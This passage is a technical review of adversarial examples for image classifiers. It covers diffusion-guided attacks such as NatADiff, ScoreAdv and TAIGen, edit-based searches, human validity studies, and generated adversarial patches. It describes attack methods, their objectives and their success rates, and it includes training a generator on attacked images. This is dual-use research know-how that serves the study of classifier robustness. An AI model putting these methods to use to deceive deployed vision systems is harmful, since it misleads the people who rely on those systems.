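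But the densities can be extremely small. Suppose a model spreads its output around each realistic CIFAR-10 picture with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixel range. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 then moves the picture 6.3 standard deviations in each of 3,072 directions. This lowers the density by a factor of more than 10²⁶⁰⁰⁰, so in practice random sampling will never produce the changed image.

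Many large systems are latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed array instead of the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model, works on arrays of 16,384 numbers, and a VAE's decoder turns the finished array into an image with 786,432 pixel values. The decoder's outputs form a set with at most 16,384 dimensions, so the model cannot produce most arrangements of pixels, including most results of pixel attacks. Whether it can produce a given image depends on the decoder, because the denoising network gives every array some density and determines only how likely each one is.

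The remaining question is how often, for a given prompt, the model produces a picture that the classifier mislabels but people label correctly.

### Adding the classifier's gradient

Adversarial guidance adds the target classifier to the sampling loop. Huang and Tang (2025) use a simple form of it in *ScoreAdv*. They choose the class y that the picture should show and the wrong label that the classifier should assign, then repeat the following at each sampling step.

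1. Take an ordinary denoising step for class y, which gives an image x̄.
2. Pass x̄ to the target classifier f and compute the gradient g of log f(wrong label | x̄), the direction in which the classifier's confidence in the wrong label rises fastest.
3. Replace x̄ with x̄ + s·σ_t²·g, and continue from there.

The factor σ_t² appears because multiplying a normal density of variance σ² by exp(s·g·x), where s is the guidance strength, gives another normal density with the same variance and its mean shifted by s·σ²·g. The shift is therefore larger at steps with more noise and shrinks as the image becomes clearer.

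Ordinary classifiers are trained on clean images, so their gradients on a partly denoised image can be useless. Collins and colleagues avoid this by giving the classifier the current estimate of the clean image instead of the noisy one. They also don't use the classifier until the noise level has fallen from 1,000 to 700.

Huang and Tang found that applying the push during more of the final steps, or increasing its strength s, fooled the classifier more often but could make the pictures worse. Collins and colleagues tried four starting strengths against a ResNet-50, with 50 images each. The network misclassified 38% of the images at a strength of 20, 62% at 50, 86% at 100 and 96% at 200. As the strength increased, the pictures also moved further from the ImageNet photographs on an automatic measure of distance.

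### A shifted distribution

Guidance can be treated as multiplying the density of each image by the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, raised to the power s. Suppose the unguided model produces a misclassified image once in 10,000 samples, and the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is 90% on those images and one in a million on all others. With s = 1, the misclassified images have a total weight of 0.00009 and the others about 0.000001, so misclassified images make up 99% of the guided samples. With s = 2, they make up more than 99.9% even if the unguided model produces one only once in ten million samples.

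A success rate of 99% is therefore compatible with almost any unguided rate. Real guidance is also cruder than this calculation. It follows gradients computed on unfinished images, and strong guidance can lead to images that the unguided sampler would almost never produce. Zhou and colleagues, however, changed only the starting noise of Stable Diffusion when they searched for images that fool detectors of generated images. Each image they found is an output of the unmodified model, though the starting noise that produces it may be improbable.

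Guidance can also produce the norm-bounded examples that researchers hoped to avoid, which differ very little from ordinary pictures. The denoising network pulls the sample towards realistic images while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the wrong label, and a realistic picture with an invisible pattern on top satisfies both. Collins and colleagues observed this with an earlier guidance method, AdvDiff, whose pictures barely differed from those the model made without guidance. In their runs, AdvDiff's gradient acted only during the last fifth of the noise levels, when the layout was already settled.

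### NatADiff: steering between two classes

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to generate images more like the real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Such mistakes often involve context, as when a network that has learned to associate sharks with open water fails on a shark lying on sand. The pictures in ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, often contain something typical of the wrong class. NatADiff is meant to add such features.

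It does so with a second prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger" for a tiger that the classifier should call toilet paper. The noise prediction becomes

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + (1 − μ)·ω·v_true + μ·ρ·v_both

where v_true is the change in the prediction caused by the prompt for the true class, and v_both the change caused by the prompt for both. With ω = ρ = 7.5 and μ = 0.2, the true class has a weight of 6 and the joint prompt 1.5. The target classifier's gradient comes on top. Before computing it, the method averages the classifier's outputs over several transformed versions of the image, because an invisible pixel pattern rarely survives cropping and rotation while a visible feature does. At intermediate noise levels, it also adds noise back and denoises again several times, which lets the sampler recover from a bad step.

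If the classifier does not give the finished image the chosen wrong label, the program tries again with a stronger push, making up to five attempts. Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images per experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one version they picked the wrong class at random, and in the other they picked the class whose name was closest in meaning to the correct one, according to CLIP's text encoder.

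The table shows the results when a ResNet-50 supplied the gradient. The third column averages the results for eight other ImageNet networks, which were not used to make the images. The last two columns give the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the mean and spread of the features a neural network extracts from them. Lower values mean more similar collections.

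| Images | ResNet-50 errors | Errors of eight other networks | Distance to ImageNet | Distance to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no attack | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Photographs, pixel attack | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – |
| AdvDiff, random wrong class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| AdvDiff, similar wrong class | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
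| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff's images fool other networks far more often than AdvDiff's do. The joint prompt explains only part of this. Without it (μ = 0), the average error over all nine networks was still 52.1% for the version with random wrong classes, compared with 56.8% at μ = 0.2. Raising μ to 0.5 increased the average to 69.5%, but some pictures then showed both objects, and others showed only the wrong one. If a picture shows only toilet paper, the label "toilet paper" is correct, even though it is counted as an error. Such cases seem to be a minority at μ = 0.2, since people shown a sample of the images reported seeing the intended class in 91% of their answers.

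The claim that these pictures resemble natural errors holds only for the version with random wrong classes. In that version, NatADiff's images are closer to ImageNet-A than AdvDiff's are, but they are also further from ordinary ImageNet photographs and of lower quality. With similar wrong classes, they are slightly further from ImageNet-A than AdvDiff's images, and even than unattacked photographs. The joint prompt contributes little here too, as the distance was already 78.9 without it. Because a distance between two collections doesn't show whether any single image lies on the data manifold, this is weak evidence for the third meaning of "contain".

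Some of the successes are due to faults in the generator. When a large vision transformer, ViT-H, supplied the gradient and the wrong class was chosen at random, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of images and other networks failed on about 70%. The distance to ImageNet rose to 88.0, and the pictures had visible artefacts. Collins and colleagues say the artefacts inflated the success rate.

They also plotted ResNet-50's internal representations of the images and found clusters between the true class and the wrong one. They take this to confirm that the method steers towards the boundary. But the method used the gradient from the same ResNet-50, and a network will probably represent images made to confuse it as intermediate, whether or not they look intermediate to a person.

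### An unguided rate hidden in the figures

Collins and colleagues do not report how often the networks misclassify Stable Diffusion's unguided pictures, since their baseline consists of photographs, but their other results suggest that the rate is high. A pixel attack on photographs raised the error of the eight other networks only from 5.7% to 7.3%. AdvDiff changes a picture about as subtly, yet the same networks misclassified 31.4% of its images. The simplest explanation is that they would have misclassified most of those images even without AdvDiff's changes.

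Two other results fit this explanation. AdvDiff's images with random wrong classes fooled other networks at similar rates, between 25.8% and 39.5%, whichever of three networks supplied the gradient. Collins and colleagues also averaged ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and grey versions of each image, which tends to cancel fine pixel patterns. This lowered ResNet-50's error rate on these images from 99.6% to 35.2%, close to the other networks' rates.

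So the unguided error rate may be near 30%, which would easily count as appreciable probability. But some of those errors may come from the generator rather than the classifiers. The prompt for each picture was just a class name, which also served as the picture's label. "Crane" is the name of two ImageNet classes, a bird and a machine, and if the model draws the wrong one, every network that recognizes it correctly is marked wrong. Stable Diffusion may also draw rare animals and tools badly. People would have to look at unguided pictures to determine how much of the 30% is due to the generator and how much to the classifiers.

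### Other ways to use the gradient

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed (June 2026), lists eighteen studies that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers, face recognisers or object detectors. Some alter the compressed code of an existing photograph, some guide the sampling, some make printable patches, and one attacks defences built on diffusion models. The survey compares attacks by criteria such as success, transfer to other models, number of queries and ability to evade defences. Its criteria do not include the error rate on unguided samples, which would be needed to judge how likely a diffusion model is to produce an image that fools a classifier without guidance.

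Three of the recent methods differ from NatADiff in what they let the gradient change.

| Method | What the gradient changes | Where the image comes from |
|---|---|---|
| NatADiff | the later denoising steps | noise and two prompts |
| ScoreAdv | the denoising steps and the starting noise | noise and a class, with an optional photograph |
| TAIGen | a few intermediate steps | a photograph |
| Adversary preference alignment | the generator's weights | a retrained generator |

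ScoreAdv runs the whole sampling process three times. After each round, it adds noise to the finished picture, nudges the result towards the wrong label, and uses it as the next starting noise. It can also blend in a reference photograph at each step, concentrating on the regions that matter most to the classifier's correct answer. With a ResNet-50 as the target, it succeeded on 97.6% of images, and nine other networks misclassified 51.2% on average. AdvDiff scored 92.1% and 49.7% in the same comparison, so ScoreAdv was only slightly better at fooling networks it hadn't targeted.

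Huang and Tang report a signal-to-noise score of 30.8 decibels for their images, which means a typical pixel differs by about 3% of the range, close to the usual 8/255 limit for norm-bounded examples. When ScoreAdv uses a reference photograph, its output is apparently a near copy. We can therefore be fairly confident that the photograph's true label still applies, but the evidence is more about images close to real photographs than about what a diffusion model produces on its own.

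*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) stays even closer to the photograph. It adds noise to a real image, then denoises it, using the classifier's gradient to alter it during only 3 to 20 steps. The method chooses steps around the noise level at which the sample begins to take on the structure of real images, and it caps the change to each pixel. For faces, with 100 sampling steps in total, altering the image at six steps fooled the classifier in 99.7% of cases and altering it at three fooled it in 77.8%. Altering it at a single step fooled the classifier in only 37.8% of cases, even with a cap twice as high.

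With gradients from a ResNet, TAIGen fooled that ResNet on 68.8% of ImageNet images, but it fooled VGG, an older network, on 91.6% and SqueezeNet, a very small one, on 96.4%, without using gradients from either. An ordinary pixel attack did the reverse, fooling the ResNet on 100% of images and the other two on about half. If TAIGen's success came mostly from the gradient, it should also have fooled the ResNet most often. Roy and colleagues may partly be measuring how poorly weaker networks classify any image that has been noised and denoised.

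Adversary preference alignment, by Jiang and colleagues (2025), retrains the diffusion model. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey, it adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs where one is preferred. It uses two stages to separate the preference for good-looking pictures from the preference for pictures that fool the classifier. The survey gives no success rate. Any such rate would describe a new generator shaped by the classifier's weaknesses, as with the retrained GANs discussed earlier, and would not measure how often the original model errs.

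### Failure rates without the target's gradient

A search can also leave the sampling alone and change only the instruction given to the generator. Each picture is then an ordinary output for some instruction, and the failure rate for that instruction is a real probability. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) took this approach with FLUX.2. This image editor is closely related to diffusion models and edits a photograph according to a written instruction.

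Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, receives the photograph and proposes three edits: a new background, different weather or light, and a change of colour or material. FLUX.2 makes these edits, and the program scores each result by the target classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label minus its confidence in the right one. Gemma then receives the scores and proposes more specific versions of the best edit. The program also combines edits, for example fog with a wet street, and keeps a combination only if it raises the score. The search stops at the first accepted error or after 100 queries to the classifier.

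This method fooled all eight classifiers most of the time, with few queries, when it started from 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. The next test is more informative about probability. Song, Go and Jung took the successful instructions for each of 430 classes and applied them unchanged to 50 new photographs of the same class, 21,500 in all. The last column gives the errors on these new photographs for instructions found against Swin, one of the eight classifiers.

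| Classifier | Search success | Average queries per success | Errors on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 33.8% |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 36.7% |
| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 | 37.5% |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 | 40.6% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 31.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 49.7% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 58.0% |

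Nobody searched for errors on the new photographs, so the last column is evidence that errors occur with appreciable probability, at least for these instructions. The rates overstate the effect of editing for two reasons. First, they include photographs that the classifier would have got wrong unedited. The ordinary ImageNet network that Xiao and colleagues tested failed on about a quarter of unaltered images, and if ResNet-50 is similar, editing accounts for only about half of its 49.5%. Second, the instructions were not a random selection, because each had already fooled Swin on at least one picture.

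A simpler search, without the three kinds of edit, the feedback or the combinations, gives some idea of how much the selection matters. Its instructions produced an average error of 31.1% across eleven networks, compared with 43.4% for the full method. This gap overstates the difference between the instructions, because each class for which a search found no successful instruction counted as 50 failures to fool the classifier.

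The labels are the weakest part of the study. During the search, whenever an edited picture fooled the classifier, Gemma compared it with the original and rejected it if the main object had changed or the edit looked implausible. Song, Go and Jung also did not count an answer as an error if the editing instruction had named that class, so a classifier was not penalised for reporting an object the editor had been told to add. Each of the 21,500 new pictures simply keeps the label of its original photograph. A new material or colour can make an object hard for people to recognise too, and some of these errors may be the editor's rather than the classifier's.

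If the labels are mostly right, the errors matter outside the laboratory. A camera could record a change of weather or background, so it is more believable that these images lie on the data manifold than that pictures steered by gradients do. Whether they do remains a matter of judgement, since FLUX.2 may leave traces in its images that no camera would.

All eight targets assign one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and none is a current vision-language model. Gemma did accept every picture that counted as a success in the search, but it had been told what the picture was supposed to show, so we don't know whether it would have named the object correctly by itself.

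## Are the images found real mistakes of the classifier?

Many of the images found are real mistakes of the classifier, but the share varies widely between experiments. People confirmed the intended label for 99.7% of one set of StyleGAN images, but for only 9% of the recognisable house numbers in another experiment. A latent search records a hit whenever the target classifier's answer differs from the label the image should have. A hit can be false in three ways, and each needs its own test.

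| What is wrong | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The picture has changed class | a 5 whose gap has closed, making it a 6 | people say what they see, without knowing the intended label, and may answer "none of these" |
| People find the picture unnatural | a dog with purple fur | people rate it among real pictures, without knowing which are which |
| The picture is on the learned manifold but off the data manifold | a face with a faint texture that no camera produces | a check against the recipe for the data, if there is one; otherwise, a detector trained to tell generated images from real ones |

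If the picture has changed class, the classifier's answer may be right, so the hit is not evidence under any of the three meanings of "contain". An unnatural look is a less serious problem. A purple dog is still a dog, so a classifier that labels it a toaster is wrong, and the hit supports existence as long as people accept the picture as legitimate. But the purple fur is evidence that the image lies off the data manifold. A picture that looks natural but lies off the data manifold can still be evidence of existence and of appreciable probability.

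### Natural pictures of the wrong thing

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 online workers check the images found by five search tools. Two of the tools search with a generator. Sinvad changes single numbers in the latent code, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's first layers. Every search began with the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, the class pizza. Two workers labelled each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded it if the workers disagreed about whether it showed anything valid.

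| Tool and data | People found the image valid | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Sinvad, MNIST | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, SVHN house numbers | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations, MNIST | 99% | 54% |
| Feature Perturbations, SVHN | 81% | 46% |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet | 100% | 100% |

Sinvad made convincing house numbers, but nine times out of ten they no longer showed a 5. Most of these hits are therefore not mistakes by the classifier, or at least not the mistakes that the tool reported. The ImageNet rows are less clear because they rest on only 20 images per tool.

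Riccio and Tonella also ran an automatic validator, SelfOracle, which did not catch this. It uses a VAE trained to reconstruct the classifier's training images, and accepts an image if the VAE can reconstruct it accurately. It accepted every image in the table. On ImageNet, the VAE had learned so many small-scale features that it could reconstruct almost any picture, including patches of texture that meant nothing to people. SelfOracle also rejected many images that people accepted. When a third tool redrew house numbers as black-and-white outlines, SelfOracle accepted 1% of them and people accepted 61%. And because the reconstruction score doesn't take the class label into account, it can't detect that a 5 has become a 1.

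An auxiliary classifier can label the images, but it can also be wrong. Song and colleagues had trained their generator to make images that their auxiliary classifier would recognise as the requested class, so this classifier will tend to give the requested label even to badly generated images.

Researchers need human labels to test automatic filters. For *CNS-Bench* (2025), a set of generated ImageNet-style pictures with increasing amounts of snow or cartoon style, annotators sorted pictures into "class", "partly class" and "not class". The middle option is useful because a picture can lose its class gradually. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) uses human judgements of generated paintings to tell whether CLIP failed to recognise the style named in the prompt or the generator never painted in that style.

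### Do the pictures look unedited?

Attacks that edit a photograph often come with the claim that people will not notice the edit. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out to test this claim properly. They begin with a photograph x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right. An edited version x′, made without a limit on pixel changes, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

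1. The label people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label.
3. The average human rating of how real the edited pictures look differs from that of the originals by at most a tolerance Δ.

This definition is narrower than Song and colleagues'. It excludes images made from scratch, such as their GAN digits, because these have no original to compare with. The third condition concerns averages, so it applies to an attack as a whole and not to any single image.

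Participants first had to pass all five items of a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To check attention, Fazlija and colleagues added three grossly distorted pictures and three items with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. They excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. The final sample was 346 participants, with 50 to 74 for each attack.

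An ordinary significance test cannot show that two sets of pictures look equally real, because a study that is too small will also find no difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes at the start that the average ratings differ by more than Δ. An attack passes only if the data rule out differences both above +Δ and below −Δ. They set Δ to 0.2 rating points after drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments. Across those groups, the average rating of real photographs deviated by up to about 0.2 by chance alone.

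All six attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and began with the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the share of attacked pictures that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can examine images, rated as modified.

| Attack | What it changes | Fooled the classifier | Rating, attacked | Rating, real | Gap | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
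| cAdv | colours of chosen regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | colours, region by region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | a diffusion model's latent code | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | diffusion sampling | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | a diffusion model's latent code | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

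No attack passed. Even AdvPP, the most convincing, had a gap more than five times the tolerance, and it fooled the classifier on only one photograph in twelve. AdvPP and ACA made people less sure of the real photographs, whose ratings fell from around 0.9 or 1.0 to 0.59 and 0.72. In a follow-up with 50 more participants, an attack designed to transfer between networks had a gap of 1.01, about the same as AdvPP's, but fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of photographs.

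Two features of the design may have made the attacks look worse than they would elsewhere. The network had adversarial training, which makes it resist small changes, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than in the papers that introduced them. Participants also saw no photographs that had passed through a diffusion model without an attack, so some of their suspicion may have come from traces left by the diffusion model rather than from the adversarial change. Neither feature seems likely to explain gaps this large.

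### An edited look is not a lost label

Nobody in the SCOOTER study named the object in a picture, so the ratings test the third condition but not the first. The success rates in the table therefore rest on the assumption that every picture kept its label. That assumption is probably close to true for the three recolouring attacks. People can see that a picture of a lizard with bright red patches has been edited, but it still shows a lizard, and the classifier is wrong about it.

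The assumption is riskier for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. An ordinary ResNet-50 not used in the search correctly classified 98.9% of the original photographs and 26.6% of the ACA images. For Swin-L, a large transformer, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 36.3%. Without human labels, we can't tell whether ACA exploits a weakness that many networks share or makes the objects hard for anyone to recognise.

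### Can software do the rating?

GPT-4o was a reasonable first screen for four of the six attacks, and it rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real. Screening every picture from one attack would cost about $5 at most, compared with £215 for a study with people. But while it filters out crude attacks, it missed most of the AdvPP images, for which a reliable judgement is most needed. It gave them an average rating of +0.50, whereas people gave them −0.52. Newer models may well do better.

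The usual automatic quality measures did worse. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one ranking, Natural Color Fool came first, although people found it the least convincing attack, and AdvPP came second to last. Sample size may explain part of this reversal. The Fréchet distance, one of the eight, tends to be too high for small collections, and AdvPP had only 241 images, while Natural Color Fool had about 2,700.

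But sample size cannot explain the results for single images. Fazlija and colleagues compared the average human rating of each picture with 15 measures that score an edited picture against its original. The best measure overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

### Images between the classes

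Some false hits are images that fall between groups of real images. A continuous generator with a connected latent space has to make such images when the groups are separate. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves a version of this that accounts for probability density.

They assume that each class lies on its own surface, that the surfaces do not touch, and that a little noise moves each real image off its surface. Their first theorem is about the region where the density of real images is at least λ. If the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, then for some threshold λ* this region covers all the surfaces but splits into separate pieces, each containing at most one class.

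The second theorem adds a generator whose codes come from a mixture of k normal distributions, and assumes that the real data form more than k separate pieces. Then, for any continuous generator, the region where generated images have density at least λ* has a different number of pieces from the corresponding region for real images. So some image has density at least λ* under the generator but below λ* in the real data. Better training cannot remove this mismatch, because the proof uses only continuity and the number of pieces.

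The theorem doesn't give the probability of the in-between images, but the isoperimetric inequality does give a minimum. Suppose a generator produces two classes equally often, the classes are at least a distance d apart in pixel space, and no step in latent space changes the image by more than L times the length of the step. The codes for the two classes must then be at least d/L apart, and the share of random codes that fall in the gap is at least

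2·Φ(d/(2L)) − 1

If d/L is 0.1, at least 4% of samples lie between the classes. A generator can make these samples rarer only by changing the image faster as it moves from one class to the other.

In-between images matter more for a latent search than for random sampling, because a good classifier's answer changes mostly in the gaps between classes, where the generator produces these images. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no true label, so the classifier's answer can't be a mistake. Song and colleagues gave the generator the class as a separate input, so it doesn't need to produce in-between images to connect the classes. It may still need to produce them within a class, for instance between 7s with a crossbar and 7s without one.

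Jang and colleagues illustrated the theorems with points in the plane, arranged in two half-moons, three spiral arms or two circles. They compared normalising flows whose codes came from one fewer cloud than there were classes with flows that had one cloud per class. At a fixed density threshold, the flows with too few clouds joined classes that were separate in the data, while the flows with a cloud for each class generally kept them apart.

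They then moved points on the curves sideways by 0.2 and searched each flow's latent space for the nearest point it could generate, which should have been close to the original point. With too few clouds, the search ended an average of 0.65 away for the half-moons, 1.52 for the spirals and 0.70 for the circles. With one cloud per class, these distances fell to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18. The missing bridges don't explain all of the improvement, because the search with one cloud per class also started once in each class, which made it less likely to get stuck on the wrong curve.

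### Does the generator err less often than the classifier?

Song and colleagues' argument that the classifier is the likelier culprit in a disagreement rests on their limit for random matrices, which stand in for the two networks. Suppose a matrix has m inputs and n outputs, its entries are independent and no larger than K, and each input changes by at most ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average change per output is at most

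4εK·√(m(m·log 2 + log(1/δ))/n) + εKm

This limit is about 144·εK for a generator that turns 128 numbers into 784 pixels when δ is 1%. It is about 1,610·εK, or eleven times as high, for a classifier that turns 784 pixels into ten scores.

This proves less than it seems to. If no matrix entry exceeds K and no input changes by more than ε, then no output can change by more than εKm. The second term is therefore a valid limit by itself, without assuming independence, and for fixed ε and K it depends only on the number of inputs. The limits for the two networks then differ by a factor of six. They are also only upper limits, and they assume the same K for both networks, although the largest weights of a generator and a classifier need not be similar.

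Experiments show that the answer depends on the generator and the search. People agreed with the intended label rather than the classifier's for most of Song and colleagues' images that fooled the classifier, but for only 9% of the valid house-number images in Riccio and Tonella's experiment with Sinvad.

### A generator trained on adversarial images

A learned manifold also includes any adversarial patterns in its training images. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, demonstrated this with MNIST digits and a small classifier that was right on 99.02% of real test digits. They applied an ordinary pixel attack to the 60,000 training images, which fooled the classifier on 51,918 of them (86.5%). They then trained a diffusion model on those altered digits, each with its original label.

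The diffusion model generated 100 new images of each digit, with no guidance from the classifier. The classifier gave 93.6% of them a label other than the requested one, including all the 9s. Its wrong answers followed the same pattern as in the original attack, with a correlation between 0.79 and 0.98 for each digit, although the diffusion model's training had not included the wrong labels. When Beerens and colleagues replaced only some of the clean training images with attacked ones, the error rate on the generated images rose roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

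Beerens and colleagues took the requested digit as the true label and reported no human labels. Most of the errors are probably still real, because the attack could change each training image by a Euclidean distance of at most 2, and a digit with that much noise is usually legible. Spread evenly, the change is about 7% of the range per pixel. If so, adversarial images have a very high probability under this generator. But they do not lie on the manifold of handwritten digits, because the diffusion model faithfully learned training data made of digits plus patterns computed to fool one classifier.

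The classifier disagreed with the requested label on 0.5% of the images from their control model, which was trained on clean digits. That is about half the classifier's error rate on real test digits, so for this generator and classifier, unguided samples are no harder to classify than real handwriting.

### Differences that detectors find and people miss

Even a clean generator's images differ detectably from real ones. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, trained networks to tell real images from generated ones. If the two kinds had exactly the same distribution, no network could be right more than about half the time on new images. They then removed more and more detail from both kinds, training new networks each time, to see when the difference would disappear. The table gives the best detector's accuracy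 on photographs of faces, for generators trained on those photographs.

| What the detector sees | StyleGAN2 | A deep VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Image shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Heavily blurred image | 74.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks only | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Image shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |

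The generators also place eyes and mouths in slightly different positions from those in real faces, so the differences are not confined to fine pixel patterns. Rafi and colleagues found the same with digits from an auxiliary classifier GAN, the type that Song and colleagues searched. A detector could still separate these digits from real ones 80% of the time after heavy blurring.

An accuracy of 75% shows only that the two collections differ. A generator that drew only smiling faces would be easy to detect, even though every face might look perfectly real. An accuracy above 99% is stronger evidence, because it means nearly every generated image has some feature that real ones lack. So under a strict reading of the third meaning, hardly any image from these generators lies on the data manifold, whether or not it fools a classifier.

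Rafi and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model behind the NatADiff images, against ImageNet photographs. Detectors were right 89.7% of the time with images of 16 by 16 pixels, and 67.8% with only a single pixel showing the image's average colour. But Stable Diffusion did not learn from ImageNet alone, so some of this difference probably comes from the choice of photographs rather than faults in the generator.

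People are much worse at this task. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of the kinds of photographs that might serve as legal evidence, people accepted 29.1% of synthetic receipts and 43.1% of synthetic pictures of damaged electronics as real. They also rejected 51.3% of the real receipts. So if people call half of a set of adversarial images fake, that means little unless the same people have also judged real images.

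The traces also vary between generators. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tests a detector that missed at most 4% of the images from GPT Image 2, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 in one collection. Its misses were concentrated among images from Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2. Song, Go and Jung used FLUX.2 to change the weather and backgrounds in photographs, so their pictures may be closer to real ones than most of the images in earlier searches. But this result comes from one detector, and a network trained on FLUX.2 images might still distinguish them from real photographs.

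## Can a generated patch be both plausible and adversarial?

A generated patch can be both plausible and adversarial, at least when people judge the patch by itself. Researchers have generated pictures of dogs that most people rated as natural and that badly impaired a detector's ability to find the people wearing them. The few pictures they tested without first searching for effective ones impaired the detector much less, in some cases no more than a blank square did, so effective patches are probably rare among a generator's random samples. Nobody in these studies asked people whether the whole scene looked natural.

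### A patch is only part of the picture

A patch is a small picture placed inside a larger one. Let x be a photograph, P = G(z) a generated picture resized to fit, and m a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The target classifier then receives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·P

In a latent search for whole images, the generator produces everything the classifier receives, but here it produces only the patch P. P may lie on a learned manifold of dogs, while the patched image x′ lies outside that generator's range and may not look like an ordinary scene. Plausibility therefore depends on both whether the patch looks like a real thing and whether the scene looks real. A dog's portrait floating beside a lemon meets only the first condition, though the same portrait printed on a T-shirt could meet both.

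The classifier's mistake depends on the scene as well as the patch. A classifier may correctly label a generated picture of a dog when it fills the whole image, and make a mistake only when the picture is pasted into the corner of another image. Patches therefore test whether a generator can produce pictures that cause errors when pasted into other images. The results are evidence about the data manifold only if a camera could record the resulting scene.

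The true label is usually more certain when only a patch is generated than when the whole image is, because a small patch leaves the original subject, such as a bee or a person, in view. But if the patch adds a clear picture of a fly to a photograph of a bee, "fly" is a defensible answer. A changed prediction is therefore better evidence of a mistake if the patch doesn't depict the predicted class.

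### Disguised patches for an ImageNet classifier

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, generated patches that push a ResNet50 towards a chosen wrong class. They made the patches with BigGAN, mainly by changing the numbers that pass between its internal layers and only slightly changing its inputs. Like images found by searching StyleGAN's styles directly, the patches may therefore lie outside the generator's ordinary range.

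They tried three main ways of putting the generated feature into an image. The simplest is a square patch covering one sixteenth of a photograph. In a "region" attack, the search replaces a block of numbers inside one layer while BigGAN is generating a whole picture, and the remaining layers blend the change into the scene. A "generalized patch" starts from a region attack, keeps the 10% of pixels that changed most, and pastes that irregular shape into other images. Square patches generally worked best, but only the region attack produces an image made entirely by the generator.

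The search minimises an average over many source images, distortions and, for patches, positions:

average of [−log f(target | x′)] + R(P)

The averaging makes the patch "universal", meaning that one patch should work on any source image. The second term, R, keeps the patch presentable:

R(P) = λ₁·V(P) + λ₂·F(P) + λ₃·H(P) + λ₄·log c(target | P)

V adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. F is high when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as fake. H is the entropy of a second classifier c, which is high when c spreads its confidence over many classes. The last term rises with c's confidence that the patch, viewed alone, shows the target class. The λs are weights. Together, the last three terms favour a patch that looks real and resembles one particular thing other than the target, but they don't specify which thing.

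In one example the target is "pufferfish" and the patch is plainly a crane. Casper and colleagues point out that the crane somewhat resembles a pufferfish in colour and pattern, and that the resemblance may be more noticeable once the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph. To that extent, they say, the patch is arguably not adversarial. They had no human ratings. They counted a patch as disguised if the ResNet50 did not assign it to the target class when shown the patch alone, and they used another network's confidence as a proxy for realism.

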